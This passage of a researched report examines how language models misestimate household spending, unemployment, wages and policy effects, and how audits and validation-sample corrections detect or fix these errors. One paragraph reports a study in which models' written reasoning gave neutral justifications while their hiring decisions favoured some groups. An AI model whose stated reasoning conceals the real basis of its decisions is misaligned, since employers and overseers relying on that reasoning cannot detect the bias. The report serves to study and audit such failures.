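The total is $5.3 billion if c is 5%, $43 billion if it is 30% and $67 billion if it is 40%. If the true value is 5%, a forecast that assumes 30% to 40% is 8 to 13 times too high. A government that relied on that forecast to raise spending by a set amount would cut taxes by far too little.

The real error in such a forecast could be much smaller, because total spending depends on the average across households, and the 5% is a median. If eight in ten households spent 5% and the other two spent 60%, the median would still be 5% but the average would be 16%. The models' figures would then be about two to two and a half times too high.

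The models also answered a slightly different question from the one survey respondents were asked. Their prompt did not mention saving or paying off debt, which may have raised their estimates of spending, because people may spend less when they see those options. It also left out the word "permanent", which probably lowered the estimates, since standard economic theory predicts that people spend more of a lasting gain than of a temporary one. The survey also records what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do. Other tasks in the benchmark avoid this problem by using households' reported spending after the 2001 tax rebates and the 2008 stimulus payments.

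The error on the income question is part of a wider pattern. Huang and colleagues found the largest overestimates in the policy and shock tasks, where models predicted stronger responses than households reported. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons between models' simulated responses and those of real participants, and in both the models also overstated the size of effects. In one, which covered 156 studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model may therefore predict a response to a policy that would have none, or react too strongly to one piece of information, as GPT-3.5 did to food prices in the inflation study described earlier.

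### Who will still be unemployed next month?

The models made the opposite mistake about unemployed people. In one task, they predicted whether an unemployed person would be employed, unemployed or outside the labour force a month later. Only about half of the sample were still unemployed, but Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted that 94% to 100% would be. The models identified no one who left the labour force.

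This can happen even if a model's probabilities for each person are correct. Suppose that each of 1,000 unemployed people has a 50% chance of still being unemployed next month, a 25% chance of finding a job and a 25% chance of giving up the search. The best single guess for each person is "unemployed", so an analyst who adds up the guesses will forecast 1,000 unemployed people instead of about 500. If each receives $1,600 a month in benefits, the analyst will forecast a cost of $1.6 million, twice the likely figure of about $800,000.

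Asking for probabilities and adding them up would avoid the problem if the probabilities were accurate. HouseholdBench does not test their accuracy for the unemployed. It does have five tasks whose answers are probabilities, such as people's own estimates of the chance that they will move house, and no model beat the no-change forecast on them. In four of these tasks, 26.9% of the answers were identical to the same person's previous answers, and the models tended to predict changes that people had not made.

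The tendency to predict the most common outcome was also strong in a task about unemployment benefits of different durations. A model that predicts nearly everyone will stay unemployed, however long the benefits last, cannot help a government decide whether longer benefits discourage people from taking jobs. GPT-6 Astra showed this tendency most strongly, choosing the most common category every time in five of the nine tasks with categories as answers.

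### Fine-tuning and averaging

Huang and colleagues tried to improve two open models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. They used 100,702 examples from the 18 ordinary tasks and none from the policy tasks, so the policy tasks would show whether the training helped with unfamiliar questions. They also had each model answer 16 times and averaged the answers. These are the relative errors on the numerical tasks:

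| Model | Ordinary tasks | Policy and shock tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Fine-tuned, average of 16 answers | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Fine-tuned, average of 16 answers | 0.87 | 1.03 |

On the ordinary tasks, both small models ended up slightly ahead of Fable 5.1, which scored 0.89. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

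The policy results are less encouraging. The researchers conclude that the gains carry over to policy tasks, and the smaller model's error did fall from 1.43 to 1.13, but that is still worse than assuming that households don't react at all. Fine-tuning alone made the larger model worse on policy tasks, and averaging only brought it back to about where it started. For a new policy, an analyst would do better with Fable 5.1 than with either fine-tuned model.

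Averaging helped the fine-tuned models because their answers varied a lot from one run to the next. But averaging two answers from a leading model (Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol) changed its numerical errors by less than 0.5%, so most of the remaining error must be the same each time.

When the answers were categories, the researchers took a majority vote instead of an average, which usually made the predictions slightly worse. If a model answers "employed" in 6 of 16 runs and "unemployed" in the other 10, the vote returns "unemployed" and discards the information that a job was fairly likely. Voting therefore strengthens the bias toward the most common outcome.

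### When an error looks like the effect of a policy

Analysts also use models to fill gaps in data. An analyst studying a job-training programme, for example, might know who took part but not what anyone earns, and use a model to estimate each person's wage. The analyst could then run a regression to compare the estimated wages of participants and non-participants.

Hullman and colleagues explain why this can fail even if the model's errors average zero. Let Z be 1 for people who took part and 0 for everyone else, and let ε be the model's estimate minus the true wage. The regression gives

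estimated effect = true effect + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

The last term is the bias. Cov(Z, ε) measures whether the errors differ between the groups, and Var(Z) measures how much Z varies. With only two groups, the bias simplifies to the average error for participants minus the average error for the others. If the model is δ/2 too high for participants and δ/2 too low for the others, then

bias = δ/2 − (−δ/2) = δ

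If the groups are the same size, the mean error is zero, yet the estimated difference is wrong by the full δ. In dollars, with a programme that really raises wages by $2,000:

| | Participants | Others | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average wage | $52,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| $1,500 too high for participants, $1,500 too low for others | $53,500 | $48,500 | $5,000 |
| $1,500 too low for participants, $1,500 too high for others | $50,500 | $51,500 | −$1,000 |
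| $3,000 too high for everyone | $55,000 | $53,000 | $2,000 |

In the second row the programme looks two and a half times as effective as it is, and in the third it seems to reduce wages. The average error in both rows is only about 3%, with almost no level error. The errors in the last row are twice as large, but the result is correct because the error is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

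More data would not help. If wages within each group have a standard deviation of $20,000 and the analyst has estimates for 10,000 people per group, the second row gives an effect of $5,000 with a 95% confidence interval of about $4,450 to $5,550. The interval is narrow but excludes the true value of $2,000.

Such an error can be large. An analyst who used the visa-record study's salary estimates to measure the pay premium for an AI job title would have found nearly four times the recorded premium.

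A more accurate model can even produce a worse result. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug increased the risk of a side effect. They used three imaginary AI systems to label which records mentioned the side effect, then estimated the drug's effect from the labels. The true effect was 1.0 on the regression's scale:

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
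|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed cases among patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed cases among other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate system produced the estimate closest to the true value, although its random mistakes still pulled that estimate towards zero, as random mistakes in yes-or-no labels usually do. The other two systems had nearly the same accuracy but erred in opposite directions.

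Yang and Wang found a similar problem with real data. They had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme and repeated the original analysis with each set of grades. The programme appeared to work in all eight analyses, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using the original human grades. GPT-oss-120B's grades agreed most closely with the human ones, but they did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

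An analyst therefore needs to check whether the errors differ between the groups being compared, which requires true values for at least some people in each group. The section on corrections explains how to use such a validation sample to remove the bias.

### Does a policy raise or lower an outcome?

Some policy questions are only about the direction of an effect, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on such questions. They started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals. Each prompt described a study's setting, the cause and the outcome, and the model had to predict one of four results: an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect.

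The researchers tested whether models did better when the evidence favoured one side of a political argument. They had four language models state which result a supporter of government intervention would expect and which a supporter of free markets would expect, without seeing the published result. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched one of them in 878 cases, the interventionist expectation in 507 and the market expectation in 371. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications, and one accepted 93.6% of them and the other 98.35%.

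On average, the 20 models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% of the time when it matched the market one, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. Seventeen of the models had a gap in this direction. The gap averaged 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones, and it was largest in health care (20.2 points) and smallest in trade (1.0). Rewording the prompt or comparing only questions of similar difficulty made little difference.

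Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of skewed reasoning, but they acknowledge that the mix of results in the published research may contribute. A simple calculation suggests that it could contribute a great deal. The interventionist expectation was correct in 57.7% of the 878 cases. Imagine a model with no political leaning that knows the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time because it is more often right. Its accuracy would be

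- **When the evidence matches the interventionist expectation:** 30% + 70% × 0.577 = 70.4%
- **When the evidence matches the market expectation:** 30% + 70% × 0.423 = 59.6%

These figures are almost identical to the models' averages. The match is partly luck, since real models could also give an answer that neither side expected. But the models' answers are consistent with this explanation, because 59.5% of those that matched one side's expectation were interventionist, only slightly more than the 57.7% in the evidence.

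Guessing of this kind could produce a gap of at most about 15.5 points, so it cannot fully explain the results for five models, whose gaps were larger, up to 20.3 points for Qwen3-8B. Training after the first stage also widened the gap in the two models for which Lee and colleagues could compare versions, from 9.9 to 20.3 points in Qwen3-8B and from 11.5 to 16.4 in Qwen3-14B.

Whatever the cause, a model that favors the more common answer will be less reliable for policies that go against the usual pattern, and users can't see this from its overall accuracy. The problem may be shrinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, among the newest models in the test, were slightly more accurate when the evidence matched the market expectation. Even newer models have since replaced them.

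The study covers only the direction of effects, not their size. A model could correctly predict that a tax cut raises spending and still overstate the increase several times over, as in the household survey. The gap also does not show whether models overestimate or underestimate effects such as the number of jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate.

### From task times to national productivity

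One widely reported economic figure relies largely on a model's own estimates. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) calculates that the AI models of the time could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade, roughly doubling the recent rate.

Anthropic began with 100,000 conversations between users and Claude. For each one, Claude estimated how long a professional would need to do the work without AI and how long the user had spent doing it with AI. The work would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and the typical saving was about 80%. The company matched the conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks and added up the gains:

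total gain = sum of (occupation's share of US wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Anthropic counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations, and it assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI over ten years. The wage shares came from official statistics, but Claude estimated everything else in the formula, including how workers divide their time between tasks.

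Anthropic checked one of these estimates, how long a task takes without AI, against recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, since Claude saw only each task's title and description. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, much as other models did with the populations of small and large areas. It also tended to overestimate overall. Showing it ten examples with their true times did not clearly help.

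The productivity figure also depends on the level of the estimates, which rank correlation does not measure. If Claude doubled every estimate of the time without AI, the calculated gain would rise sharply. Claude estimates the times with and without AI separately, so there is no reason to expect their errors to match and cancel out in the ratio.

Suppose every task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, a saving of 80%. The table shows how the 1.8-point figure would change if these times were wrong:

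| Time without AI | Time with AI | ln(ratio) | Implied productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.61 | 1.8 points a year |
| 60 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.20 | 1.3 points |
| 90 minutes | 36 minutes | 0.92 | 1.0 point |
| 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 0.51 | 0.6 points |

The third row is a realistic concern because Claude has no data on any time users spend checking or finishing the work after the conversation ends. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller time savings (56%, 40%, 26% and 14%), and that one found a loss of time.

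METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied a similar measure to seven of the research organisation's technical staff. GPT-5 estimated how long their work with Claude Code, a programming agent, would have taken without AI. People also estimated the times for 34 of these tasks. GPT-5's estimates were usually higher than theirs, and the two typically differed by a factor of two to three. The human figures were also estimates, so this comparison does not measure the model's error.

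According to the model's estimates, the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real increase in productivity, partly because the model may overestimate times. People also use AI where they expect it to help most, and they use it for work they would otherwise have skipped, which made up about 47% of the estimated time in one person's sample. If a programmer spends ten minutes building a convenient tool that would have taken five hours by hand, this counts as almost five hours saved, even though nobody would have spent five hours on it.

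Anthropic has since lowered its figure for a different reason. Anthropic (2026) introduced new measures of how people use Claude, based on conversations from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that these included the first systematic data on how often Claude fails at a task, and that accounting for failures roughly halved the forecast. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* puts the new figure at about 1.0 percentage point a year. Counting failures does not correct errors in the estimated times, so if Claude overestimates how long people need without AI, even the lower figure is too high.

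## Which audits detect the distortions?

No single test detects every distortion. Comparing estimates with true figures shows whether a model's estimates are too high or too low, and changing one detail of a prompt shows whether that detail changes the estimate, but each test can miss distortions that the other detects. Some of the gaps that audits report may be noise. New York City requires audits of some hiring software, but the requirement does not appear to cover the salaries the software recommends.

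### What each design can find

Take the invented job that pays $60,000 to every man and woman who does it. A reference audit compares a model's estimates with that figure, and a matched-prompt audit compares the estimates for men with those for women:

| Estimates for men and women | Reference audit | Matched-prompt audit |
|---|---|---|
| $66,000 and $66,000 | +10% | No gap |
| $63,000 and $57,000 | 0% | $6,000 |
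| $69,000 and $63,000 | +10% | $6,000 |

A reference audit could also find the gap in the second row if it calculated errors for women and men separately. That requires wage records that include each worker's sex, which the main official survey of US employers does not collect.

A reference audit's result applies only to the kind of case it tested. Hullman and colleagues argue that a model that matches human data in one setting may still make systematic errors in a related one. They were writing about simulated experiments, but the same is true of wages, where accuracy on national averages is little evidence of accuracy on local or entry-level pay.

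An audit that reported only correlations would have missed the overstatement in the two large comparisons mentioned earlier. Models overstated the size of experimental effects in both, but their predictions still correlated with the real effects at roughly 0.5 and 0.85.

A matched-prompt audit does not require a true value, so it works even for negotiation advice. However, it cannot detect an error that affects everyone equally, such as the one in the first row.

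Trabelsi and colleagues first compared errors on matched job records. That comparison alone couldn't show whether the job titles caused the difference in errors, so they then swapped the titles. An auditor could study gender the same way, using survey records that include both sex and earnings.

### Large gaps without any bias

Suppose a model's estimates for two prompts vary independently around the same value, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of σ√2. The average size of a bell-curve variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

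average absolute difference = σ√2 × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

If σ is 10%, the average difference is 11.3%, and about 48% of pairs differ by more than 10%, with no bias at all.

If a model is biased and consistently gives one group 1% more, the average absolute difference rises only from 11.28% to 11.31%, but the average signed difference rises from zero to 1%. An audit for bias therefore needs signed differences.

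The Indian audit RupeeBias reports an average gap of 20.2% as its headline result, but this figure ignores the direction of the gaps. Random variation with a standard deviation of about 18% would produce the same figure. Most models did rank the groups more consistently than chance would predict, which suggests that the gaps are not all noise. Nair and colleagues' comparisons of selected pairs, which include direction, are better evidence of bias.

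They also report the largest gap between any two identities in a category, which is harder to interpret because chance alone makes it larger when an audit compares more identities. If each identity's average varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2%, the largest gap will average about 4.7% among five genders and 8.2% among 30 regional identities.

Minimum randomness, which both Nair and colleagues and Trabelsi and colleagues used, makes an answer easier to reproduce, but it can exaggerate or hide a gap. Suppose a model answers either $60,000 or $65,000, with these probabilities:

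| | Women: $60,000 / $65,000 | Men: $60,000 / $65,000 | Gap at minimum randomness | Average gap over many ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 51% / 49% | 49% / 51% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Case 2 | 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% | None | $1,500 |

At minimum randomness the model always gives its most probable answer, so the audit finds a large gap in the first case and none in the second. Repeated queries at the ordinary randomness setting would show the average gap that users face.

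A model set to minimum randomness also remains sensitive to wording. Nair and colleagues asked each question in two or three wordings and checked whether the identities ranked in a similar order each time. They counted a correlation of at least 0.85 between rankings as strong agreement. In English, no model reached that level in any category, and the average correlation was about 0.32.

### Control pairs

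An auditor can find out how much of a gap comes from sensitivity to wording by adding control pairs, whose prompts differ only in something irrelevant. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. These shares are statistically indistinguishable, so what looks like gender bias could be sensitivity to wording.

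The control must change about as much text as the edit being tested. As Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens they paraphrased in patient descriptions from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed about whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. Changing one name would look harmless compared with a control that rewrote half the prompt.

An audit that repeats the same prompt still needs a control pair. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but only two of those effects remained significant when the researchers compared them with the effects of paraphrases.

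Their method can still find a real bias. They asked models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject's gender changed Qwen3-32B's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but the signed analysis showed a clear shift away from "professor" when the biography was about a woman. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which makes the test stricter, so a real effect could fail it. The models chose between fixed answers in these experiments, and a similar test of wages might give different results.

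A demographic label sometimes has a clearly larger effect than a control word. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant control word "standing" at the same place in a text. On average over five models, "Black" raised an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Subtracting the control word's effect leaves increases of about 0.110 for "Black" and 0.033 for "White".

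A wage audit could use an unrelated personal statement as a control. If "I am from a village" lowers a salary estimate by $3,000 and "I am left-handed" lowers it by $2,000, most of the first reduction may come from adding any personal statement.

None of the pay and price audits described earlier seems to have included a full set of such controls. Every prompt in RupeeBias contains an identifying statement, so none has an irrelevant statement in its place. The salary experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues compares AI titles only with non-AI ones. Noise is unlikely to explain their result, because it is an average signed change over 495 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.99% to 11.35%. A control would be more useful for testing whether the models respond to AI in particular or to any fashionable specialty, for example by swapping in titles that mention blockchain.

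Some audits partly test how a model responds to details that should not matter. Born and colleagues used several names for each sex in their study of negotiation advice, so differences in the advice given to different women's names can show how much an arbitrary change of name matters. Geiger and colleagues included fictional and fraudulent universities in their salary prompts and found highly inconsistent results. Fictional universities have no graduates whose pay could justify a different recommendation, so ChatGPT was responding to a label that carried no real information.

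### How many queries are enough?

For a test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of queries is

queries per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If repeated estimates have a standard deviation of $5,000 and the true gap is $1,000, the audit needs 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392 queries about women and 392 about men. If the true gap is $500, it needs four times as many, or 1,568 for each group.

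If the gap were $1,000 in men's favour and the scatter were the same, the woman's figure would still be higher in 44% of individual pairs. Screenshots like those of o3's salary advice therefore provide almost no evidence.

The smallest gap in the second experiment by Born and colleagues was 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting a gap that small takes about 800 queries per group, while detecting the largest takes about 50. They ran far more queries than either gap requires.

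An audit that covers many jobs needs many fewer queries if it matches the prompts, asking about the same jobs for women and men. If pay varies between jobs with a standard deviation of $30,000 and the auditor asks about different jobs for each sex, finding a $1,000 gap takes about 14,100 queries per group. Matching removes that variation from the comparison.

Repeating one prompt thousands of times gives a precise answer about that prompt only. Suppose the gap itself varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of τ. An audit that uses k wordings and runs each version m times has

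standard error of the average gap = √(τ²/k + 2σ²/(k × m))

If τ is $2,000 and σ is $5,000, the same 392 queries per group can give very different precision:

| Wordings | Runs of each version | Queries per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 392 | $2,032 |
| 49 | 8 | 392 | $457 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | $320 |

Detecting a $1,000 gap with 80% probability requires a standard error of at most about $357, so only the last design is precise enough. Running a single wording more times could never reduce the standard error below $2,000.

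### Realistic prompts

A statistically sound audit can still test a situation that few users encounter. In the earlier studies, adding detail to the prompt narrowed some gaps and widened others, so an auditor has to test both short and detailed prompts.

The size of the gaps also depends on the kind of question. Nair and colleagues found that the gaps were largest for counter-offers in DeepSeek V3.2, for starting salaries in Sarvam 105B, and for raises in most other models. They conclude that an audit of a single scenario may not generalize. An audit in a single language may not generalize either, because the effect of Hinglish varied by model.

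RupeeBias and the salary experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues both used single questions with no earlier conversation. But a chatbot that stores information about its users may have someone's age or home town on record when they ask about pay. To test whether this changes the answer, an auditor could ask the same question from two accounts whose histories differ in one detail. Kearney and colleagues used a similar design, but the earlier conversations in their study differed in much more than the user's gender.

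Nair and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could, because reasoning settings differ between developers and would have made the comparison uneven. The drawback is that many people use these models with reasoning on.

Web search raises a similar problem. Many people use it, but it turns a test of estimation into a test of lookup, and the result depends on which pages the model finds that day. To find the source of an error, an auditor needs results with and without search and a record of the pages the model used.

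Any result also becomes outdated when the developer changes the model. Of the details Geiger and colleagues varied, the ChatGPT version and whether the prompt came from the employee or the employer made the largest differences. Nair and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of nine model versions. An audit report should therefore state the exact version and date, and the auditor should repeat at least part of the test after each update.

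### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

New York City's law (2021) defines an employment decision as screening candidates for employment or employees for promotion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines screening as determining whether someone should be selected or advanced. Neither definition mentions pay, so a program that only recommends a salary for a successful candidate appears to fall outside the law. If a program both selects candidates and suggests their pay, the required audit covers only the selection. The law also doesn't cover a jobseeker's own conversation with a chatbot,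 since it applies to employers and agencies.

In addition, the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who treats the output as one of several equally important factors does not need an audit.

Applying the law's calculations to salaries anyway would give misleading results. For tools that score candidates, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates

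scoring rate = share of a group with scores above the median

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group

A ratio of 1 means that the group does as well as the highest-scoring one. Now treat recommended salaries as scores, with equal numbers of women and men in each job:

| Recommended salaries | Median | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One job: men $60,100, women $59,900 | $60,000 | 0 |
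| One job: men $63,000, women $57,000 | $60,000 | 0 |
| Junior job: men $50,000, women $45,000; senior job: men $150,000, women $130,000 | $90,000 | 1 |

A $200 gap affects the ratio as much as a $6,000 one. In the last row, women get at least 10% less in both jobs, but the ratio shows perfect equality because everyone in the senior job is above the median and everyone in the junior job is below it. A model that set every salary 20% too high would leave all three ratios unchanged.

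The ratio is more informative when all the candidates apply for the same job and the recommendations vary. If the recommendations follow bell curves of equal width, the smallest and largest gaps in the second experiment by Born and colleagues would give ratios of about 0.89 and 0.64. An auditor using the ratio this way would notice the larger gap but still wouldn't know its size in dollars.

Even for hiring, the required audit normally uses data on real applicants and is neither a reference audit nor a matched-prompt audit. Because the applicants may differ in their qualifications, an unequal ratio doesn't show that the tool treats equally qualified people differently. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or location.

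The law sets no standard for statistical significance, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool scores 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82. If the tool treated both sexes alike, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

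The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. Enforcement may become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. Stricter enforcement could lead to more audits of hiring tools, but under the current definitions it would not extend them to pay recommendations.

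## Which corrections work?

The most dependable remedy is to check a random sample of cases against their true values and adjust the average by the error found. This works even with a poor model, but it corrects averages rather than individual estimates, and it can't be used on negotiation advice, which has no true value to check against. Instructing the model takes less work, but the effects are unpredictable. Giving the model a published figure helps if the figure is for the right job and place. Changes to a model's internals have narrowed gaps in hiring decisions, but nobody seems to have tested them on pay.

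### Instructions and deleted details

A one-sentence instruction is easy to add, but its effect varies. Cohen and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to ignore location narrowed the gap between countries but did little to narrow the gap between age groups. Nair and colleagues found that adding a sentence about fairness widened one model's gaps.

An instruction that works in a simple test can also fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had commercial and open models decide which job applicants to interview. They tried four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. The models showed little bias with a simple prompt. When the researchers added details such as the company's name and culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview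 rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite the instructions. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications, so reading it would not have revealed the bias. An employer has to test an instruction in the full prompt it will use.

Deleting a detail from the prompt is safer than asking the model to ignore it, provided that nothing else reveals it. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the male version of a résumé received a higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers tested these two sets of cues separately on 300 résumés, the male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations tested. The name, title and pronouns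 raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

Removing the name would therefore have left much of the gap. Real résumés may contain fewer such words, since the researchers inserted them deliberately. But ordinary facts can also reveal identity. Karvonen and Marks found that models became biased when an otherwise anonymous résumé mentioned a college such as Morehouse, most of whose students are Black.

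Neither remedy touches level error. A model that overprices every freelancer will still do so after it stops distinguishing between them.

### A reliable figure

A published figure can also remove level error. GPT-5.4's estimates came within 0.1% of official national wages on average when OpenAI told the model to use an official source. Supplying a valuation or a previous salary nearly eliminated the differences in offers between names, but the offers then followed that figure, even if it was unfair.

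Retrieval, in which software finds documents and adds them to the prompt, has the same weakness. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that every model showed more gender bias when the retrieved documents were stereotypical and less when they were counter-stereotypical. The questions were not about pay, and there seem to be no tests of whether retrieval corrects biased pay figures. But a salary tool that retrieves mainly job adverts from expensive cities would probably reproduce their high pay in its estimates.

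A correct figure can lead a model to predict a change in the wrong direction if the model has to adapt the figure. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a model to simulate how online shoppers would respond to new features in their delivery options. In reality, the share choosing same-day delivery fell by 0.6 percentage points. The unaided model predicted a fall of 3.5 points. When the prompt included the actual shares of past orders by delivery speed, the model predicted a rise of 0.04 points. The researchers think this happened because one option accounted for 97% of choices, which encouraged the model to pick it almost every time.

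### Correction with a validation sample

Instead of putting known values into the prompt, an analyst can use them to measure the model's error and remove it afterwards. This takes three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the cases and find their true values.
2. Subtract the model's estimate from the true value in each, and average the results.
3. Add that average to the mean of all the model's estimates.

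In symbols,

corrected mean = mean of all estimates + mean of (true value − estimate) in the sample

Suppose a model's estimates for 10,000 jobs average $64,000. An analyst checks 200 of the jobs at random and finds the estimates $4,000 too high on average, so the corrected mean is $64,000 − $4,000 = $60,000. If the errors have a standard deviation of $12,000, then

standard error = $12,000 / √200 ≈ $850

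and the 95% confidence interval runs from about $58,300 to $61,700.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It works because the 200 estimates have the same average as all 10,000, apart from chance. The formula adds one average and subtracts the other, so they cancel and leave the mean true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, the corrected figure is unbiased at any sample size.

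Averaging the 200 true wages without using the model would be less precise. If pay in these jobs has a standard deviation of $30,000, the standard error would be about $2,120, and the analyst would need to check 1,250 jobs to match the corrected figure's precision. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: using the model reduces the required sample by about R², the share of the variation that the model explains. Here the variance of the errors is 16% of the variance of pay, so R² is 84% and the required sample falls from 1,250 to 200. The paper's formulas become less accurate with fewer than 20 checked cases.

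A bad model offers no such saving. If its errors had a standard deviation of $40,000, the corrected mean would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be about $2,830, larger than that of the mean of the 200 true wages alone.

### When the correction fails

The sample must be random. If the analyst checks only large employers that publish their pay, and the model is just $1,000 too high for those, the corrected mean will be $63,000. The sample must also come from the population being estimated, since the error in national wages may differ from the error in small towns. The true values must be current. If they are two years old and wages grow by 4% a year, the corrected mean will be about 7.5% too low.

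Each new model or prompt needs its own correction. The gap between women and men that Born and colleagues measured was ten times as large in one model as in another. Yang and Wang had several models label Russian state television reports in place of human coders. Officials appeared more likely to get credit for good economic news when some models did the labeling, as in the original study, but more likely to get the blame for bad news when others did. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), which uses the method to correct errors in automated scoring, therefore calculates a separate correction for each combination of task, model and set-up.

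Subtracting $4,000 from each estimate removes the average error, but the estimate for any one job will typically still be off by thousands of dollars.

### Gaps between groups

One overall correction leaves group gaps intact. Suppose that half of the 10,000 jobs belong to men and half to women, that true pay averages $60,000 for both, and that the model's estimates average $66,000 for men and $62,000 for women:

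| | Men | Women | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimates | $66,000 | $62,000 | $64,000 | $4,000 |
| After one overall correction | $62,000 | $58,000 | $60,000 | $4,000 |
| After a correction for each group | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | none |

The overall correction makes the average exactly right but turns an overestimate for women into an underestimate.

The salary estimates that Trabelsi and colleagues collected were 11.03% above recorded wages for AI jobs and 3.51% above for other jobs. Dividing every estimate by 1.0727 would remove the average error, but the estimates for AI jobs would still be 3.5% too high and those for other jobs would become 3.5% too low.

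Separate corrections need more data. With 100 checked jobs in each group and the same scatter as before, the standard error of the corrected gap is about $1,700. Detecting a $1,000 gap reliably requires a standard error of $357, which would take about 2,260 checked jobs per group.

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) describes the equivalent for regressions. The analyst runs the regression on the model's estimates, runs it again on the model's errors in the validation sample, and subtracts the second result from the first. For example, the training programme in the section on policy analysis raises wages by $2,000 but appears to raise them by $5,000. If the validation sample shows errors of +$1,500 for participants and −$1,500 for others, the correction is $3,000 and the corrected effect is $2,000.

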